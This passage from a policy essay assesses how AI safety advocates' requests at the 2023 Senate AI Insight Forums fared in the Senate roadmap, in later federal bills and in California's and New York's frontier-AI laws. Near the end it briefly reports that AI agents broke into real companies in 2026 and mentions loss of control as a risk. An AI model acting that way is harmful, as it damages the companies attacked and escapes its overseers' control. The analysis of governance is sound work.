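The five advocates made about twenty requests, counting overlapping ones once. The table sorts them by what the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group did with them. "Adopted" means the senators asked for much the same thing. "Funded on paper" means they put the request on their list of spending priorities. "Reduced" means they kept the subject but asked for something well short of the request, such as a study or a nonbinding standard.

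| Request | What the senators wrote | Outcome in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research on AI safety | Develop legislation to advance research on the risks of AI capabilities | Adopted |
| Money for methods of evaluating dangerous models | Fund testing at NIST, the AI Safety Institute and the nuclear weapons agency | Funded on paper |
| Money to enforce chip export controls | Fund staff and software for BIS | Funded on paper |
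| Compulsory testing before release | Develop a framework on when to require it | Reduced |
| Liability for developers | Consider whether the law needs new or clearer standards | Reduced |
| Compulsory cybersecurity rules | Support the development of security standards | Reduced |
| A regulator's control over publishing model weights | Investigate open and closed release | Reduced |
| A duty to monitor models and report harm after release | Explore a centre for sharing warnings | Reduced |
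| Ways to verify what a computing cluster is doing | Investigate whether security mechanisms on chips are feasible | Reduced |
| Non-profit frontier laboratories in several democracies | Develop legislation on international research institutes | Reduced |
| International rules on dangerous systems | Make sure agencies can work on agreements about AI | Reduced |
| Licences or approval for the most powerful systems | Nothing | Absent |
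| Power to halt development or switch a system off | Nothing | Absent |
| A new federal authority for advanced AI | Nothing | Absent |
| Registration of large training runs | Nothing | Absent |
| A registry of advanced chips | Nothing | Absent |
| A study of keeping advanced chips in large, supervised data centres | Nothing | Absent |
| A law that Section 230 does not cover generative AI | Nothing | Absent |
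| Protection of state liability law from federal override | Nothing | Absent |
| An agreement among countries not to build smarter-than-human AI | Nothing | Absent |
| **Total: 20** | | **Adopted 1, funded on paper 2, reduced 8, absent 9** |

Some rows are arguable. A strict reader would mark Bengio's laboratories "absent", because the senators' international institutes had no safety purpose. A generous reader might mark the power to stop a dangerous model's sale "reduced", because the senators wanted committees to consider classifying such models, which could have a similar effect. Neither change would add to the single request that the senators adopted.

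The proposals in the "reduced" rows lost much of their detail. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, asked Congress to make developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so that victims would not have to prove a company was careless. Arnold wanted victims to be able to recover the full cost from any company responsible, and wanted limits on contracts that shift the blame to smaller firms. Arnold also pointed out that if Congress punished companies whose models were stolen but let them publish weights freely, a company could escape liability by publishing. The senators gave liability two sentences and mentioned none of these measures.

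The requests made at the forums had very little effect. Those about chips did best. Congress gave BIS a budget about a fifth larger for fiscal 2026, and the Chip Security Act, if it passes, will go further than the senators had asked. But many supporters of those measures were worried about China, not about loss of control. A later Senate liability bill, covered in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, would treat AI systems as products, as Arnold had asked. Its sponsors, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, were not in the working group, and Congress has not passed it.

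### Testing before release

The table does not show why a request got into the roadmap. The senators may have included it because a guest persuaded them, because they already favoured it, or because people across Washington were discussing it. Compulsory testing before release is the best request to examine closely, because all five advocates wanted some version of it and others had publicly proposed it.

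The proposals ranged from the reports to the AI Safety Institute that Bourgon suggested to the proof of safety that Russell and Bengio wanted. Arnold asked for a legal duty to check models for abilities that criminals could misuse and for unexpected abilities, such as acting on their own. An agency would keep the standards up to date. Some guests at the fourth forum also suggested testing before deployment, but for uses such as lending and policing, and to check for civil rights and public safety problems.

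The senators had heard most of this before the forum on doomsday scenarios met:

| Date in 2023 | Who | Position on testing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Sam Altman of OpenAI, at a Senate hearing | The government should consider licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability |
| 21 July | Seven AI companies, at the White House | A voluntary promise to test before release |
| 25 July | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, at a Senate hearing | No release until a model has passed safety tests, some of them by outsiders |
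| 7 September | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | Testing as a condition of a licence |
| 30 October | President Biden, by executive order | Developers of the largest models must report their safety test results to the government |
| 15 November | Senators Thune, Klobuchar and others, in a bill | Companies certify that AI in the most critical uses meets federal standards |

Russell and Bengio also testified at the July hearing. The official record (U.S. Senate, 2023) lists Bengio as a witness alongside Amodei, and Russell wrote that his forum statement drew in part on what he had told the same subcommittee. On the day of the hearing, Tegmark's institute published its own five principles for oversight (Aguirre, 2023, *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*). So three of the five advocates, or their organisations, had already made their case to Congress in public, and there is a transcript of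 the hearing.

Biden's order went furthest because it was in force. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological. Arnold saw it as official acknowledgement that developers need to test models before deployment. But it only required reports, as Bengio had pointed out, so a company with a bad test result had to tell the government but could still release the model.

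Altman, Amodei, and Blumenthal and Hawley had all accepted the principle of compulsory tests, and their proposals had given different answers on when a requirement would be justified. The sentence in the roadmap was weaker because it asked committees to work out the answer.

The forum may still have affected the sentence. Afterwards, Young wanted a method for measuring levels of risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* (2023). The senators recorded in their appendix agreement among the guests on "standard baselines for risk assessment", and five months after the forum they asked for an "analytical framework". The idea of measuring risk plausibly passed from the forum to the roadmap, but the legal duty did not. Two Republicans also signed a document accepting that a requirement might sometimes be right, although Hawley, also a Republican, had already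 gone further.

In practice, the request achieved nothing, as no committee is known to have written the framework. In 2026 the Trump administration began testing models before release, but it was reacting to what Anthropic's Mythos could do to software, and companies were free to decline.

The roadmap's request on AGI is more likely to reflect a guest's influence, because it resembles Omaar's proposal. If her access did shape the request, the influence came from one of the sceptics, who thought the talk of doom was overblown. The idea of treating a model like nuclear secrets did not come from any of the five advocates. It may have come from the ninth forum, whose guests included Charlie McMillan, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, but that is a guess.

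### Companies and civil rights groups

Other groups with seats at the forums got more of what they wanted in the roadmap. All the guests at the second forum had backed the spending target that the senators adopted, and the appendix gives the schedule for reaching it: $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026.

Executives and investors were the largest group at that forum, but the guests who backed the spending also included Tegmark, Alondra Nelson, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Tyler Cowen, who later declared the AI safety movement dead. Nelson and Venkatasubramanian attacked the roadmap for favouring industry, though everyone at their session had supported its main spending figure. They had wanted the spending to come with protections for the public, but the roadmap recommended the spending without them.

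Civil rights and accountability groups got one firm commitment, which was the senators' support for a strong federal privacy law. Lewis, the head of Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, had told the sixth forum that a comprehensive law of this kind should be the first step. The senators also listed what the law should cover. They said nothing as definite about frontier models. But many companies also wanted a single national privacy law, because it would replace differing state rules.

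Such groups did about as badly as Bourgon when they asked for limits that companies or agencies disliked. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union attended the ninth forum, on national security. He told Miller that "enforceable safeguards for civil rights and civil liberties have barely taken shape" in that field and that Congress had to fill the gap. The roadmap's national security section contains no such safeguards.

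| Group | Places at the nine forums | Firmest success in the text | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade associations | 77 | At least $32 billion a year for AI | Congress did not provide it |
| Civil rights and accountability groups | 24 | Support for a comprehensive privacy law | A House committee cancelled its vote on the main bill in June 2024 |
| Safety advocates | 3, plus Russell and Bengio | Legislation on research into AI risks | Related bills stalled |

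The number of seats a group had does not explain these results well. One group had 77 seats and another had three, but neither got its firmest success turned into law. Requests did well in the roadmap's text if nobody important in the room opposed them.

Congress usually does nothing, so companies that wanted to avoid binding rules could lose every argument at the forums and still keep the law as it was. The table leaves out this advantage. Not every company wanted to avoid such rules, since Altman and Amodei had both told senators they favoured tests.

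### Why access and influence come apart

Political scientists have studied this gap for decades, mostly in fields older than AI. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. The organisation told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors.

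The experiment is strong evidence about access, because offices were randomly assigned what they heard, but it did not measure whether the donors changed anyone's mind. It also suggests some caution about the forums. If officials choose whom to meet partly by how much the visitors already matter to them, an invitation can be a sign of influence as well as a source of it. The only comparable figure on AI concerns Europe. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay that argues for more advocacy, industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did.

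In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington. They chose the issues by asking lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, so that the sample would not consist only of famous fights. On about 60 per cent of the issues, policy did not change over four years. The resources of the two sides explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and failed campaigns. The researchers attributed most of it to the advantage of existing law, which stays in place whenever Congress cannot agree.

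Winning little in the first few years is normal, so the advocates' low score does not show that Bourgon or Tegmark argued badly. A side that wants a new law also starts from a worse position than a side that wants to prevent one, however many seats each has. The 5 per cent figure may be misleading, though, because existing law may already reflect what wealthy groups won in earlier rounds, and a study that starts with today's law would miss that.

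The most useful theory here comes from *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006), which argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them to do more, rather than buying votes or converting opponents. Suppose a senator has 100 hours of staff time a week and cares about both farm policy and AI. If a group supplies 20 hours of research and drafting on AI, the office will get further with AI because the work takes less of its own staff's time, even though what the senator wants hasn't changed. By this account, a group should look for allies, then give them facts, arguments and finished text.

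The forums were a poor way to do that. Bourgon and Bengio each had up to five pages and a share of two hours, and they addressed four hosts with different views, a few other senators and many staff. Nobody there had the task of writing a bill. The Center for AI Policy, which had no seat, came closer to Hall and Deardorff's description when it wrote a complete bill and offered congressional offices whatever parts they wanted. That did not produce a law either, because few senators wanted to license AI models, and help with drafting is of little use to a senator who does not want the bill. The chip measures fit the theory well, because senators worried about China already wanted stricter controls and had a use for technical help.

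### Gains and costs outside the text

A seat may have been worth having for reasons that comparing documents would not show. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports that on the day of the last forums the senators said they had learned a great deal, and Rounds said the group was looking at "five or six" bills, which he did not name. Senators usually say such things after events they have organised, but Young, Rounds and Schumer later sponsored the bill to put the AI Safety Institute on a legal footing, and more staff than usual had come to the eighth forum. An aide who heard Casagrande explain what his firm had tested could draft a better question about biological weapons two years later, though nobody has published a study of whether any did.

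The most visible gain was respectability, which is also the hardest to value. In 2022 few people would have expected the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to tell senators in their own building that smarter-than-human AI would probably cause human extinction. But the forums could also make the risk seem less urgent. According to the Washington Examiner, Schumer told reporters that the guests had been calmer than the public debate, and Zvi observed that existential risk got relatively little time across the nine forums. A senator who read only the summary would correctly learn that experts disagreed a great deal, but might conclude that there was no hurry.

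The forums also took up the advocates' time. Bengio thanked 13 people for comments on his statement, and Bourgon thanked five by name along with outside advisers. That is a real burden for a small organisation, but it amounts to weeks of work. If the forums held up legislation, as critics of the process said, the delay was a greater loss, but nobody can show that they did.

A more worrying possibility is that guests kept quiet to protect their access, but the public record gives this little support. The best evidence against it comes from Tegmark. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* reported that he said publicly, on the day of the second forum, that lawmakers were not acting fast enough on existential risk. He welcomed the roadmap in May 2024, but the next month the Future of Life Institute again asked for licences, audits and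 assessment before deployment. It warned that the senators' deference to committees could delay a law "until it is too late for effective policy intervention". Janet Haven and Maya Wiley had also attended the forums, and both criticised the roadmap. We can't know what guests chose not to say, and Bourgon, Russell, Bengio and Arnold may simply have been busy that week.

### What advocates concluded later

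Bourgon's institute decided that ordinary political persuasion would not be enough. Gretta Duleba, whom Bourgon had thanked for help with his forum statement, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* at the end of May 2024, two weeks after the roadmap. Her aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She argued that lawmakers trade one thing for another, so the usual process would weaken a bill meant to prevent extinction until it could no longer do so. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they came to believe that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, and she wanted the institute to say so bluntly.

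The table of twenty requests fits Bourgon's description of compromise well. Four advocates asked for some form of licence, which the roadmap does not mention, and all five asked for compulsory tests but got a framework. But her strategy was not only a reaction to the roadmap, because she had already told the senators that the methods of the past fifty years would not work. The failure of a modest request also does not show that a much larger one would do better, and no government has agreed to the shutdown she wanted.

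Green-Lowe drew a different lesson in 2025. He thought too few people were asking lawmakers for laws, and that lawmakers did not have to accept the whole argument about extinction first. His series *An Activist View of AI Governance* argued that without active advocates, good policy ideas have almost no chance against political opposition and inertia. He estimated that American work on AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and said the ratio should be reversed. He argued that the main problem, AI companies' strong private incentives to take risks, is already well understood, and that changing those incentives takes political effort more than further study.

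If Green-Lowe is right, the senators asked for more analysis when there was already plenty. But he was writing partly to raise money. In the first post of the series, he said that the Center for AI Policy would have to close unless it found new funds within 30 days, and it did close. *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, a post-mortem from September 2025, blames hiring mistakes as well as donors, who it says set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy and prefer to pay for research.

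The difficulty of measuring effects was central to Green-Lowe's dispute with the donors, as it was to judging the value of a seat at the forums. In a later comment, he said the donors had told him other organisations were more cost-effective, but could not or would not say which effects were cheaper elsewhere or how they had measured them. Nobody had a good way to measure the effects of his own work either, since a meeting with a congressional aide may matter three years later or never.

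That is also the main reply to people who think quiet work with Congress has failed. Relationships take years to build, so advocates need them before a crisis makes lawmakers want advice. Green-Lowe accepted this himself when he warned that closing his group would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. Events in 2026 give the reply some support. After AI agents broke into real companies, members of Congress wrote three serious frontier bills within months, and they needed people who could explain evaluations and licences. Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that change tends to come late and all at once also supports the reply.

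The reply excuses almost any result. If private work takes years to have an effect, neither two years without a law nor five would show that it had failed. One test would be to ask the drafters of the 2026 bills where they got their ideas and whom they had known before the crisis. Without such interviews, we can't rule out that the bills owe as much to the break-ins and the headlines as to private meetings. Many advocates had moved towards public campaigning by then. The 2026 essay on political will cites a survey from that February in which AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities.

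### The laws that states passed

Safety advocates in the United States have won binding law on frontier models from states rather than from Congress. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm, and asked a group of experts for advice instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group published in June 2025, dealt mainly with frontier models and left out subjects such as jobs and the environment. The senators' roadmap had covered subjects as varied as space debris and fentanyl. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a binding law on frontier models.

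Under that law, a large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not punish employees who warn about dangers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, a risk the roadmap never mentions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with tighter reporting deadlines.

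These are partial wins against the twenty requests. Neither state requires a licence or gives a regulator a general power to stop a model before release, and California's law does not set a test that a model must pass. But the request for a duty to report incidents has in effect succeeded, while the senators only suggested exploring a centre for sharing warnings.

California also took a different route. Senator Scott Wiener had a bill before the state had an expert report, and he rewrote it after the report came out. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group absent from all nine attendance lists in Washington, was an official sponsor of SB 1047, which in California means it helped develop and promote the bill. That is close to the help for an ally that Hall and Deardorff described. Advocates also had easier conditions than in Congress, because one party controlled the legislature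 and the governor's office, and a minority could not block a bill by insisting on 60 of 100 votes. Some advocates worked in both places, so knowledge from the forums may have helped in California, though nothing on record shows that it did.

Congress could still undo these gains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework and warned that one sentence in a statute could override state law years before a working federal regime was built, leaving no one protected in the meantime. It also pointed out that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the framework left the federal testing centre to develop those methods later with the companies it would be testing. Arnold had asked Congress in November 2023 for a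 clause to keep federal law from overriding state liability rules. The senators left it out of the roadmap, and by 2026 it had become one of the most contested points in every federal bill.
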